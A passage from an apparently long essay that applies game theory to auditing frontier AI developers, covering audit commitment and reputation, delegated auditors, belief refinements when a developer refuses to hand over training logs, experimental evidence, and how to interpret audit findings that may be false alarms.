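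The cost of the audits a regulator commits to can also affect how strict the underlying rules should be. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (Jaag, 2026) compares three ways for a regulator to learn what firms are doing: its own monitoring, certification, and reports backed by random audits that the law obliges it to carry out. Keeping firms' reports truthful takes more audits when their activities are allowed to diverge more, so expensive audits favour a higher charge on this divergence from the start. Jaag's model concerns networks of producers, but a similar trade-off could arise for AI. If permission for larger training runs gives developers more to gain from a false report, a regulator with costly audits has a reason to set a lower limit on the size of runs.

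### Reputation and past violators

Even if nothing forces a regulator to keep its promise to audit, it may do so to protect its reputation. Suppose it deals with the same developers repeatedly, and they would never trust it again if it skipped the promised audits. Skipping them lowers its loss by 4 per developer in the current round, but raises the loss from 4 to 11.4 in every later round. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile if the regulator gives the next round at least 35 per cent of the weight of the current one.

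That condition is easy for a patient agency to meet, but it assumes that developers notice a broken promise. If the regulator promises to give each of ten reports an independent 50 per cent chance of being audited, there is a 17 per cent chance that it will audit three or fewer even if it keeps its promise. Confidential audits make a breach even harder to spot. Publishing the draws and the number of completed audits would help, without revealing what the regulator found.

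Developers may also be unsure whether the auditors are competent. *Signaling with Audits* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a tax agency that is either strong, so its audits always discover the truth, or weak, so they never do. Only the agency knows its type, and it commits to an audit rule before taxpayers report. With the costs and fine of the running example, if taxpayers think the agency is at least 80 per cent likely to be strong, a weak agency can copy a strong one and everyone reports honestly. Both types then audit up to half of low reports.

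If the fine rises from 50 to 60, the agency needs a better reputation, with at least an 83 per cent chance that it is strong. This is because the agency in the model wants revenue, so when the fine is high, a strong agency would rather audit slightly less often, let people cheat and collect the fines. A regulator that values a confession as much as an exposed violation has no such motive, so this is a poor argument for low fines in AI. But the model suggests that a young agency with few engineers could deter violations before it has the skill to detect them. The bluff would probably not last, because a developer that has been through a weak audit knows what to expect from the next one.

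In the model, a strong agency can prove its strength only by auditing so much that the audits use up everything it gains from honest reports. Publicity costs less, and Kotowski and colleagues note that the IRS publicises tax-fraud cases just before the April filing deadline.

A regulator may need fewer audits to deter developers from hiding violations if it commits to auditing past violators more often. Suppose again that each audit imposes a loss of 5 in staff time on the audited developer, and that an exposed violator must undergo ten extra audits. Its total loss from exposure then rises from 50 to 100, ignoring the delay. To deter hiding, the regulator needs to audit only 24 per cent of other reports of compliance, compared with 44 per cent without this rule. If the threat works, the extra audits never take place.

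This threat is also easier to believe than a general promise to audit. If a past violation suggests that a company is careless or dishonest, the probability of another may exceed 12.5 per cent, and the regulator will want to audit anyway. The main danger is a mistaken finding, which would subject an innocent developer to ten more audits. A company that trains one frontier model a year might also discount audits a decade away.

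### Delegating the audits

A government can also delegate its audits to someone who has no wish to cancel them. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government that gives a manager authority over tax audits can do as well as it would under full commitment. The manager's pay depends only on aggregate figures that everyone can observe. The government does worse if it keeps the authority and commits to the same aggregates itself.

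In the running example, a contractor that receives 12 for each audit and spends 10 on it would want to carry out every audit it could. But it would earn more by spending only 2 and finding nothing. Delegation thus prevents cancelled audits but gives the contractor a reason to do careless or dishonest ones.

The best evidence on how to deal with this comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment that changed these arrangements. According to 3ie, which publishes impact evaluations, the sample contained 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 entered the new system and 240 kept the old one.

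Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The reform greatly reduced the share of plants that auditors falsely reported as compliant, and the plants responded by polluting less.

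This is stronger evidence than a laboratory game, because real firms changed expensive behaviour. It doesn't show which part of the reform mattered most, since the treated plants received random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. The repeat checks may also be harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure a chimney again a few weeks later or rerun a test on a stored model, but it cannot repeat an interview with an engineer who has since left or inspect a log that no longer exists.

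*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private auditors for AI. Governments set safety targets and license private regulators, and AI companies must use these regulators to show that they meet the targets. Investing in good detection tools costs a regulator 1 unit more than not investing, and raises its chance of detecting unsafe development from zero to 60 per cent. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how safely to work.

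Suppose the government offers private regulators 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch. A regulator that invests deters its companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and loses 1. A regulator that doesn't invest breaks even, so none invest and the companies remain unsafe. The bounty recreates the commitment problem inside the private regulator, because a regulator that audits well has no unsafe companies to catch and so earns no bounty.

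Bova and colleagues recommend paying the 1.2 to every regulator and taking it back from any that miss an unsafe company. A regulator that invests now earns 0.2, while one that doesn't loses its payment and earns nothing. In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies that imitate whoever is doing well, this "vigilant" scheme led many, but not all, regulators to invest where the risk was high enough to matter. It also slightly increased regulation in cases where society would have preferred companies to move faster.

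The scheme works only if the government eventually finds out what private regulators missed. If the government discovered only one in five of these failures, a regulator that didn't invest would keep its payment four times in five, and the payment would have to exceed 5 to make investment worthwhile. The model also matches companies to regulators, so it leaves out the pressure on auditors to please the clients that choose them. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this pressure can ruin an audit system, which is a good reason for a government to assign AI auditors itself.

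### When discretion is better

A rule made in advance can waste audits on developers that the evidence has already cleared. A regulator that must audit half of all reports of compliance, regardless of the flag, loses 4 per developer, while one that makes no commitment and can follow the flag loses only 0.6. Until someone can write a rule that takes good evidence into account, it may be better to let officials choose whom to audit, especially since new kinds of evidence about training runs appear every year.

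Rules can also be based on wrong numbers. Suppose a legislature fixes the audit rate at 50 per cent because it believes audits catch 80 per cent of violations, but developers know that they catch only 70 per cent. Violators then expect to lose 17.5 on average from being caught hiding, so they all hide, and the regulator loses 18 per developer. If the regulator also knew the true figure and had discretion, it would audit more often and lose 13.3. A fixed rate of 60 per cent would have deterred hiding for an extra 0.8 per developer, so a legislature that is unsure how many violations its audits catch should set a higher rate.

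Das and colleagues offer some support for fixed rules. They find that, under certain conditions, an auditor gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the mix of reports it receives. But their result assumes a population so large that no single report changes the total, whereas one frontier developer can easily be a tenth of the industry. The result also covers only reports, so it doesn't justify ignoring other evidence, such as a whistleblower's account or power meter readings.

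A mixed rule can keep much of the value of both approaches. The law could require the regulator to audit every flagged report of compliance and one in eight of the others, chosen by public draw, and leave it free to audit more. In the running example, this rule deters hiding whether or not violators can disguise themselves from the sensor, and costs less than 1.4 per developer. Relying on the flag alone would cost only 0.2, but would fail once a developer learned to fool the sensor.

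## Beliefs after moves that the equilibrium excludes

A regulator that has not committed to an audit rule chooses its response after seeing what a developer did, so that choice depends on its beliefs about the developer. Bayes' rule cannot supply those beliefs when every developer is expected to act the same way and one does not. Suppose all developers are expected to hand over their training logs, and one refuses. What the regulator would believe about that developer can determine whether the others keep handing over theirs.

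### A developer that refuses

This case is the same as the running example except that developers cannot confess and the prior probability of a violation is 10 per cent instead of 20 per cent. An audit is still worth its cost only if the probability of a violation exceeds 12.5 per cent. Every developer has complete logs, so none can claim that the logs never existed.

Refusing protects trade secrets worth 5. An audit costs any developer 8 in disruption, and it costs a violator a further dF = 40 on average. Even without an audit, the logs expose a violator with probability g, and the violator then pays the fine of 50.

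| | Hands over logs | Refuses, no audit | Refuses, audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant developer | −5 | 0 | −8 |
| Violating developer | −5 − 50g | 0 | −48 |

If everyone hands over logs, a clean set leaves the probability of a violation at 10 per cent or less, and the regulator does not audit. This is an equilibrium only if nobody gains by refusing. Let a be the probability that the regulator would audit a refusal. A compliant developer gains from refusing if 8a is less than 5, and a violator gains if 48a is less than 5 + 50g:

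$$a<\frac{5}{8}=0.625\quad\text{(compliant)},\qquad a<\frac{5+50g}{48}\quad\text{(violating)}$$

The regulator must therefore be willing to audit at least 62.5 per cent of refusals, and more than that if g is above 0.5. It is willing only if it thinks a developer that refuses is at least 12.5 per cent likely to be a violator. But neither type ever refuses in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule gives

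$$\mu=\frac{0.1\times 0}{0.1\times 0+0.9\times 0}$$

which is zero over zero. A regulator that settles on 13 per cent would audit every refusal, so nobody refuses. A regulator that settles on 12 per cent would audit none. Everyone would then gain by refusing, and the equilibrium would collapse. As long as the equilibrium lasts, there are no refusals to show which figure is right.

The game has another equilibrium, in which everyone refuses. The probability of a violation stays at 10 per cent, so the regulator audits nobody, and no developer wants to give up its secrets without getting anything in return. The regulator loses 10 per developer in undetected harm, compared with 10(1 − g) when everyone hands over logs. If g is 0.4, the regulator's suspicion of refusals reduces its loss by 4 per developer. If g is 0, the logs expose nobody, and the suspicion only makes each developer lose 5.

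These calculations apply for g up to 0.86. Above that, violators would rather refuse and face a guaranteed audit than hand over their logs, so refusals would occur in equilibrium.

### Beliefs that fit the strategies

Game theorists have proposed several rules for choosing beliefs after moves that the equilibrium excludes. The loosest is weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium (weak PBE). It permits any belief from 0 to 1 after a refusal to hand over logs, so the equilibrium in which everyone hands them over satisfies it.

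Fudenberg and Tirole's stricter version matters when there are several players or several moves. Its rule of "no signalling what you don't know" means that one developer's refusal must not change what the regulator believes about another developer with an independent training history. Two regulators that see the same refusal must also draw the same conclusion from it.

Bayes' rule then applies again to the developer's later moves. Suppose the regulator puts the probability of a violation after a refusal at 0.3, and the developer then declines an interview, which violators do five times as often as compliant developers. The odds of a violation rise from 3:7 to 15:7, and the probability rises to 0.68. Under weak PBE, the regulator could choose any probability here too, because the whole sequence of events had probability zero.

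These restrictions don't specify where the initial 0.3 came from. They were also developed for a particular class of games. The game theorist Igal Milchtaich calls the general notion of PBE "somewhat nebulous". Watson proposes a condition called plain consistency, which similarly requires independent updating. It also works in games with infinitely many possible moves, such as those where a player can declare any amount of compute. The next concept on the list may not be defined in such games.

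That concept is sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. It treats an unexpected move as the result of a tiny mistake. Every player is assumed to make every possible move with at least a very small probability, so Bayes' rule always applies. The beliefs must then be the limit of the Bayesian ones as the mistakes become ever rarer. If violators refuse by mistake k times as often as compliant developers do, the belief after a refusal is

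$$\mu=\frac{0.1\,k}{0.1\,k+0.9}$$

This is 0.1 if k is 1, 0.125 if k is 9/7 (about 1.29), and 0.5 if k is 9. Sequential equilibrium requires beliefs at different points of a long game to be consistent with each other, but it doesn't restrict k. In a game as short as this one, it therefore allows every belief that weak PBE allows. Narrowing them down requires asking why a developer might refuse on purpose.

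### Who could gain from refusing?

The intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), limits what the receiver may believe after an unexpected move. The receiver must give probability zero to any type that could not gain from the move, provided some other type could. A type could not gain if its equilibrium payoff is higher than the most it could get from the move, across all responses that are optimal for the receiver under some belief.

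In Cho and Kreps's best-known example, a stranger chooses beer or quiche for breakfast in front of a bully who wants to fight only a weak opponent. The stranger is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. Strong strangers prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche. The preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the stranger and avoiding a fight is worth 2. In one equilibrium everybody eats quiche, because the bully would take a beer drinker for weak and start a fight. Weak strangers already get 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, while strong ones get 2 and could get 3 from beer. The bully should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is strong, and the equilibrium fails.

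The criterion excludes neither type when a developer refuses to share its logs. The regulator's most favourable response for the developer is not to audit, which gives a compliant developer a gain of 5 and a violator a gain of 5 + 50g. Since both types could gain from refusing, the regulator may hold any belief about which type refused, and the equilibrium with full disclosure of logs survives.

A stronger rule compares how easily each type would be tempted. Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, introduced divine equilibrium, under which an unexpected move must not make the regulator more suspicious of the type that has less reason to make it. The rule called D1 goes further and gives that type probability zero. Let D(t) be the set of audit probabilities at which type t strictly gains from refusing, and D⁰(t) the set at which it breaks even, counting only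 audit probabilities that are optimal for the regulator under some belief. D1 excludes type t if, for another type t′,

$$D(t)\cup D^0(t)\subset D(t')$$

In words, the condition is that t′ would strictly prefer refusing to the equilibrium whenever t would find refusing at least as good. Every audit probability has to be considered, because a regulator whose belief is exactly 12.5 per cent is indifferent about auditing. D therefore runs from 0 to 0.625 for a compliant developer and from 0 to (5 + 50g)/48 for a violator. The regulator must attribute a refusal to the type with the longer range.

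| Chance that logs expose a violator (g) | Compliant developer gains if a is below | Violator gains if a is below | Belief about a refusal under D1 | Do all still hand over logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.10 | Compliant | No |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.36 | Compliant | No |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | Any | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.89 | Violating | Yes |

If g is below 0.5, D1 requires the regulator to believe that a developer that refuses has complied, so the regulator cannot justify an audit. Both types then gain by refusing, and the equilibrium fails. If g is above 0.5, the regulator must believe that a developer that refuses has violated the rules, so it audits and neither type refuses.

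Divine equilibrium gives the same answer here for g below 0.5. It caps the probability of a violation after a refusal at the prior of 10 per cent, which is too low for an audit. The two rules can give different answers if the prior is higher. With a prior of 0.2 and g = 0.45, clean logs would still lower the probability of a violation to just under 12.5 per cent, so the regulator would not audit developers that handed them over. D1 again requires the regulator to treat a developer that refuses as certainly compliant, whereas divinity lets it keep the probability of a violation at 20 per cent and audit the refusal, which preserves the equilibrium.

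In many economic models, the intuitive criterion excludes no equilibria but divinity excludes some. *The Intuitive and Divinity Criterion* (Munoz-Garcia and Espinola-Arredondo, 2011) works through several. Another example is the strange equilibrium that Pruzhansky found in the tax game, where people with low incomes overstate them to avoid an audit. It survives the intuitive criterion unless honesty is worth more to taxpayers than the tax they could evade. In the version for developers, an audit costs a compliant developer 25 and everyone confesses. A compliant developer would gain from reporting compliance if the audit probability were below 20/25 = 0.8, while a violator would gain only if it were below 20/65, or about 0.31. Under D1, the regulator therefore attributes an unexpected report of compliance to a compliant developer, and the equilibrium fails.

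Banks and Sobel proved that signalling games always have a divine equilibrium, so the refinement never excludes every equilibrium. Cho and Sobel (1990) use a similar result for a related, stricter refinement. Among the equilibria in which logs are refused, the one in which every type refuses passes every test. Each type would lose at least 5 by handing over logs, however the regulator responded, so no belief the regulator might hold about a volunteer would give any type a reason to hand them over.

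### Treating refusal as guilt

In this example, a compliant developer has secrets worth 5 to hide and less to fear from an audit than a violator does. So when logs seldom expose violators, a compliant developer is more likely to refuse than a violator is. Refusal suggests guilt only when the logs pose a substantial risk of exposing a violator.

The value of g probably differs between kinds of log. Complete records of chip use would often reveal a run much larger than the declared one, so a developer that withholds them deserves suspicion. Records of safety tests might not show that the developer skipped a test or failed to record it. Refusing to hand over those records is therefore weaker evidence of guilt, even though a skipped test may be the more serious violation.

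The regulator can also change what a refusal means by changing the developer's reasons for it. If handing over logs costs s in lost secrets instead of 5, the violator has the longer range when

$$\frac{s+50g}{48}>\frac{s}{8}\quad\Rightarrow\quad g>\frac{s}{10}$$

Suppose the loss falls from 5 to 1 because inspectors read the logs on the developer's premises and take no copies. The critical value of g then falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Protecting trade secrets thus makes refusal more suspicious, because the developer has fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

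The inference would be stronger still if a developer that hands over clean logs also got a faster decision worth 6. A compliant developer would then gain 1 by handing them over, which is more than it could get by refusing, even if no audit followed. A violator would expect 6(1 − g) − 5 − 50g = 1 − 56g, so it could gain from refusing if g is above 1/56, or about 2 per cent. In that case, the intuitive criterion implies that a developer that refuses is a violator.

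None of this is needed if the law penalises refusal itself, as European law does for technical documentation. With g = 0.4, a guaranteed penalty above 25 would deter both types from refusing, whatever the regulator believed about them. A rule to audit at least 62.5 per cent of refusals would do the same. If the rule works, there are no refusals to audit, and if one does occur, following the rule reduces the regulator's payoff by at most 10.

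Punishing a refusal as if it proved the underlying violation is much harder to defend. If a refusal comes from a misunderstanding between lawyers that is equally likely at every developer, the probability of a violation is still 10 per cent, and presuming guilt would be wrong nine times in ten.

### Objections to the refinements

D1 is very sensitive to payoffs that the regulator can only estimate. Let g be 0.4. If the secrets are worth 5, a compliant developer gains from refusing at audit probabilities up to 0.625 and a violator up to 0.52, so D1 requires the regulator to be certain that a developer who refuses is innocent. If they are worth 3, the limits are 0.375 and 0.48, and the regulator must be certain of guilt. The required belief switches at a value of 4. No regulator could value a developer's trade secrets that precisely, and it would be odd for its belief in the developer's guilt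 to jump from 0 to 1 because of a small revision to the estimate.

The rule also does not account for how much each type stands to gain. At g = 0.4, an unaudited refusal is worth 25 to a violator and 5 to a compliant developer. If both expected an audit with probability 0.3, the violator would gain 10.6 on average and the compliant developer 2.6. Most people would guess that the violator is more likely to refuse. Under D1, the regulator still attributes the refusal to the compliant developer, because only that type would gain from refusing at audit probabilities between 0.52 and 0.625, though both may consider those probabilities unrealistic.

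Another objection concerns what a developer that refuses could credibly say. Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, look for unexpected moves that unambiguously identify one group of types. The group must contain exactly the types that gain from the move, whatever the receiver believes about which member made it. In a common class of signalling games, this criterion selects the same outcome as D1, which gives D1 a plausible rationale.

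The story doesn't fit a developer's refusal to hand over logs. Suppose a developer refuses and claims that only a compliant developer would do so. If the regulator believed this, it would not audit, so a violator would gain by making the same claim. The claim therefore cannot single out compliant developers. A claim on behalf of both types also fails, because the regulator might believe it faces the violator. The equilibrium in which everyone hands over logs therefore passes this test, even where D1 rejects it.

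This objection can be answered at a prior of 0.1. If violators refused as often as compliant developers, only one refusal in ten would come from a violator, and the regulator would still be right not to audit. The developer's argument fails only if violators refuse at least 9/7 times as often as compliant developers. At a prior above 0.125, this reply no longer works, and the case for D1 is much weaker.

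In *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, Fudenberg and He (2017) make the broader complaint that most work on refinements judges beliefs inside an equilibrium without explaining how players came to play it. They also point out that the intuitive criterion and divine equilibrium implicitly assume that players are certain of one another's payoffs. They instead derive the beliefs from experience.

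### Learning what a refusal means

In a learning model, an off-equilibrium move is rare rather than impossible. New players do not know how others will respond, so some try unusual moves to find out. If one type has more reason to experiment than another, receivers will meet that type more often after the unusual move, and they can apply Bayes' rule to what they have seen.

*Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) begins with an example in which a sender, equally likely to be a high or a low type, chooses whether to enter or stay out. Staying out gives everyone 0. If the sender enters, the receiver accepts or rejects. The high type gets 2 if accepted and −2 if rejected, and the low type gets 1 if accepted and −3 if rejected. The receiver wants to accept if the chance of a high type is above one in three. In one equilibrium both types stay out, because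 the receiver would assume that anyone who entered was a low type and reject them. The intuitive criterion allows this equilibrium, but D1 excludes it.

The same players may also meet repeatedly, with senders who at first are pessimistic about being accepted. If the senders care only about the present, neither type ever enters, so nobody learns anything and the equilibrium lasts for ever. If they are patient, they enter several times to test the receiver. The high type always gets 1 more from entering than the low type, so it keeps trying for at least as long. The receiver eventually learns that entrants are often high types and starts to accept them. With one set of starting beliefs, this happens when players value the next period at least 92 per cent as much as the current one.

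The general version has large populations in which old players leave and new ones arrive. One type is more compatible with a move than another if the move is strictly best for the first type whenever it is at least as good as any alternative for the second. Fudenberg and He prove that the more compatible type makes the move at least as often as the other while learning. After an off-equilibrium move, long-lived receivers therefore don't lower the odds of the more compatible type relative to the other type below the prior odds, as long as the more compatible type could gain from the move.

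When g is below 0.5, the compliant developer is more compatible with refusing to hand over logs, meaning that a violator with the same experience would find refusing worth trying only if a compliant developer did too. The regulator would then come to believe that a developer who refuses is a violator with probability 10 per cent or less. It would not audit, and the practice of handing over logs could not last. This answers the objection about the size of the gains, at least for players who learn in this way, because the result depends on whether refusing is worth trying at all. Above 0.5, the suspicion that keeps everyone handing over logs is consistent with the learning argument but does not follow from it.

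The result is weaker than D1 because it limits the probability of the less compatible type without setting it to zero. With a prior of 0.2 and g = 0.45, it would let the regulator keep auditing refusals. When players also know one another's payoffs, Fudenberg and He find that divine equilibrium lies between two conditions, one that every learning outcome must meet and one that guarantees an outcome can arise from learning. Both results rely on some technical assumptions about strict preferences. *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017) extends compatibility to games other than signalling games.

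Knowing the payoffs can also stop the learning. In the equilibrium where everyone refuses, a developer that understands the game never tries handing over its logs, because doing so lowers its payoff by at least 5 whatever the regulator does. The regulator's opinion of volunteers would therefore stay as it was at the start.

Most of these assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. The model matches a very large number of anonymous players at random, so nobody worries about being recognised, but a frontier developer that refused to hand over its logs as an experiment would face the same officials the following year. Players in the model also learn the sender's true type after every encounter, whereas a regulator learns it only by auditing, and its audits miss one violation in five.

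The regulator may also see too few refusals to learn from them quickly. Suppose every developer that refuses is compliant, and the regulator wants to rule out the possibility that one in eight is a violator. If one in eight were, each audit of a refusal would expose a violation with probability 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1, and the regulator would need 29 clean audits in a row before the probability of such a run fell below 5 per cent. With a handful of developers that seldom refuse, this could take decades. Learning gives a good reason to prefer some beliefs to others, but an AI regulator would have to reach those beliefs mostly by argument rather than from audit results.

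### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people's beliefs after unusual moves follow any of these rules. In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990) ran 13 sessions with students from three American universities and technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Six people formed three new anonymous pairs in each period, and most games lasted ten periods. In each pair, the sender learned its type and chose one of three messages, then the receiver saw the message and chose one of three actions. Each point was worth 25 cents.

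Six of the games had two equilibria, one of which passed a stricter test than the other. The table gives results for four of these games in periods 6 to 10, when players had some experience. Universal divinity is a stronger form of divinity that, like D1, puts all the probability on the type most likely to deviate.

| Stricter equilibrium against its rival | Stricter | Rival | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
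| Sequential against merely Nash | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive against merely sequential | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divine against merely intuitive | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universally divine against merely divine | 37% | 32% | 31% |

The first two refinements do well, and the last has almost no advantage over its rival. The case of the refused logs, with a prior of 0.1, is most like the third game, because the intuitive criterion allows the equilibrium in which everyone hands them over but divinity rules it out. In that game, outcomes matched the divine equilibrium about four times as often as its rival, but nearly half matched neither. The other two games tested even stricter refinements. The stricter equilibrium accounted for 20 per cent of outcomes in one, against 43 per cent for its rival, and for 56 per cent in the other, against 6 per cent.

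The contrast grew sharper with practice. In some 20-period sessions, every outcome in the second half matched the intuitive equilibrium in the game that tested it. The universally divine equilibrium fell to 23 per cent, against 47 per cent for its rival.

A refinement that predicted well in one game predicted badly in the next, so the table does not show that people follow the refinements as far as divinity and no further. Because the refinements are nested, both equilibria in the third game satisfy the intuitive criterion, but together they account for only 53 per cent of outcomes. Banks and colleagues conclude that no refinement worked in every game, and that an equilibrium is more likely to appear if simpler rules of thumb, such as avoiding the worst outcome, also favour it.

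Most of the departures from equilibrium came from the senders. In all six games, each equilibrium had both types sending the same message, but players often chose the message that was better for their own type. In the game that tested the intuitive criterion, 90 per cent of one type sent the intuitive message and only 50 per cent of the other did. If developers behaved like this, some would refuse to hand over their logs even where theory predicts that none would, and a regulator could learn something about a developer's type from its refusal.

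In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt (1993) changed the payoffs of their games without changing the set of equilibria. The changes altered how play developed from period to period, and with some payoffs the less refined equilibrium appeared more often. Their explanation is that receivers form beliefs early, while senders are still trying different messages. Those beliefs can survive after senders stop using a message, even if they would be unreasonable under a refinement.

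*Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* compares this explanation with a broader model of learning. Brandts and Holt's account correctly predicts which way players switch, but the broader model better predicts how fast. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* also reports evidence of learning, from an experiment with simulated markets in which firms could waste money to show investors that they were valuable. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often predicted badly when another equilibrium made everyone better off, and investors based their bids mainly on what they had learned from firms' earlier choices.

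This makes the first few refusals important for a new audit regime. Officials may see refusal as normal commercial caution if the first cases come from developers with valuable secrets and clean records, but they may treat every later refusal as an admission of guilt if the first one conceals a serious violation. Either belief could last for years on very little evidence, because developers would adapt to it and stop producing the cases that might correct it. The regulator therefore has a reason to audit early refusals even when it thinks a violation is unlikely, and to publish how many turned out to be innocent.

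## Interpreting an unexpected audit finding

An audit finding comes from a test that sometimes errs, so what it means depends on the test's error rates. The intuitive criterion and D1 are for interpreting choices, and nobody chooses a finding. They do apply when a developer refuses to hand over its logs, because the regulator can ask which type of developer would gain from refusing.

Suppose a regulator has committed to enough audits that no developer gains by breaking the rules on purpose, and then an audit finds a violation. If audits never accuse a compliant developer, as in the running example, this finding has zero probability under the model, so something in the model must be wrong.

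| Explanation | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The developer complied and the audit erred | A second audit by another method finds nothing |
| Honest mistake | The developer broke a rule without meaning to | The error sits openly in the records, and the developer gained nothing from it |
| A type the model left out | For example, no realistic fine deters this developer, or it does not know what happened in its own run | Altered records and repeated violations, or staff who learn of the violation from the auditor |
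| Wrong assumptions about payoffs or detection | Complying costs more than 20, or audits catch less than 80 per cent of violations | Violations at several developers in a short time |

### When the audit can err

Let audits wrongly accuse 1 per cent of compliant developers. A finding is now possible even if everyone complies, so Bayes' rule applies again. But if the prior probability of a violation is exactly zero, the rule implies that every finding is false, however many there are. A sensible model also needs some real violations, so suppose that 0.2 per cent of developers violate by mistake. With a detection probability of 0.8, the probability of a violation after a finding is

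$$\frac{0.002\times 0.8}{0.002\times 0.8+0.998\times 0.01}=\frac{0.0016}{0.01158}\approx 0.14$$

Of 100,000 audits, 160 would correctly report a violation and 998 would wrongly report one. Although a finding has a likelihood ratio of 80, it is still probably false because violations are rare.

The probability after a finding depends heavily on the rate of mistakes, which nobody has measured. It would be 7 per cent if 0.1 per cent of developers broke the rules by mistake, and 45 per cent if 1 per cent did.

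If a second audit's errors are independent of the first audit's, another finding multiplies the odds by 80 again and raises the probability from 0.14 to 0.93. If the second audit finds nothing, the probability drops to 0.03. But as with repeated flags from one classifier, a second finding raises the probability much less if the same cause can produce both errors.

| Share of false alarms that a second audit repeats | Probability of a violation after two findings |
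|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 93% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 50% | 20% |

The second audit should therefore use a different kind of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An engineer's account and a power reading are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The last three methods rely on people and need little new technology, but developers could probably get round the first three until research on them advances.

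Even a reliable second audit does not show why a violation happened. Suppose that one developer in a hundred violates deliberately because no realistic fine deters it, and that 0.2 per cent of the rest violate by mistake. After one finding, there is a 51 per cent chance of a false alarm, a 41 per cent chance of a deliberate violation and an 8 per cent chance of a mistake. After two independent findings, the figures are 1, 82 and 16 per cent. The second finding nearly rules out a false alarm, but a deliberate violation is still about five times as likely as a mistake, because audits catch both equally often. To tell them apart, the regulator needs evidence of intent, such as messages between engineers or a deleted file.

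A regulator can detect wrong assumptions about payoffs only across many audits. If 0.2 per cent of developers violate the rules and 1 per cent of compliant developers set off a false alarm, the probability of two or more findings in ten audits is 0.6 per cent. That probability rises to 52 per cent if one developer in five is violating, which would suggest that the rules cost more to follow than the regulator thought. But it also rises to 27 per cent if the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, so the regulator would have to check that rate before blaming the developers.

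### Measuring a rare error

The false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is invented, and a real one would be hard to establish. A regulator would need to audit 299 compliant developers without a single false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. After 20 such audits, it could only say that the rate is probably below 14 per cent. If the false-alarm rate were 14 per cent, the probability that the finding in the example indicates a violation would fall from 14 per cent to about 1 per cent.

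*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related limit for tests of an AI model's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model errs at a rate ε and the auditor has m examples with known answers, the auditor cannot detect miscalibration when m × ε is below about 1. Halving the error rate therefore at least doubles the number of examples needed. Without known answers, no number of queries is enough in the worst case. Similarly, hundreds of real audits of training runs reveal little about false alarms if nobody ever learns which findings were wrong.

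Auditors could practise on staged runs, whose history they know because they arranged it. Rahman and Tajdari measured the error rates of their telemetry classifier this way. Staging a realistic dispute over a missing log or an engineer's memory would be harder, so a regulator may end up with reliable estimates of its sensors' error rates but only rough guesses for other kinds of evidence.

### Fining developers that are probably innocent

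False alarms create a dilemma for the regulator. To deter deliberate violations, it has to make violating at least 20 worse than complying, and compliant developers now risk the fine too. With a fine of 50 after every finding, the audit rate a must satisfy

$$a\,(0.8-0.01)\times 50\ \ge\ 20\quad\Rightarrow\quad a\ge 0.506$$

If the regulator keeps to this rule, no developer violates on purpose. About six in seven fines then go to compliant developers, and the rest go to developers that violated by mistake. The fines deter deliberate violations only because the regulator imposes them even when it believes the developer probably complied.

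Suppose instead that the regulator fines a developer only when it is at least 95 per cent sure of a violation. While all developers are trying to comply, a single finding never makes it that sure, so it fines nobody and violating becomes profitable. Violations then increase until 19 per cent of developers violate, at which point a single finding is enough to make the regulator 95 per cent sure.

| Certainty required for a fine | Violation rate needed, one finding | Violation rate needed, two independent findings |
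|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.14% |
| 95% | 19% | 0.3% |

A high standard of proof protects the innocent but leads to more violations, unless the evidence can meet that standard even when violations are rare. Two independent findings meet a 90 per cent standard for a fine even if no developer breaks the rules deliberately, because honest mistakes alone make violations common enough.

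The regulator can also make each audit stricter or more lenient. *Inspection and crime prevention* summarises how Avenhaus and colleagues solve this problem. For each false-alarm rate α, they look for the test δ that misses the fewest violations, assuming that the violator uses whichever method ω is hardest to detect:

$$\beta(\alpha)=\min_{\delta}\max_{\omega}\beta(\delta,\omega)$$

Here β is the probability of missing a violation. Using β(α) in the inspection game then gives the best α. For a rough idea of the trade-off, suppose audit scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both types, and a cut-off with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate catches 80 per cent of violations.

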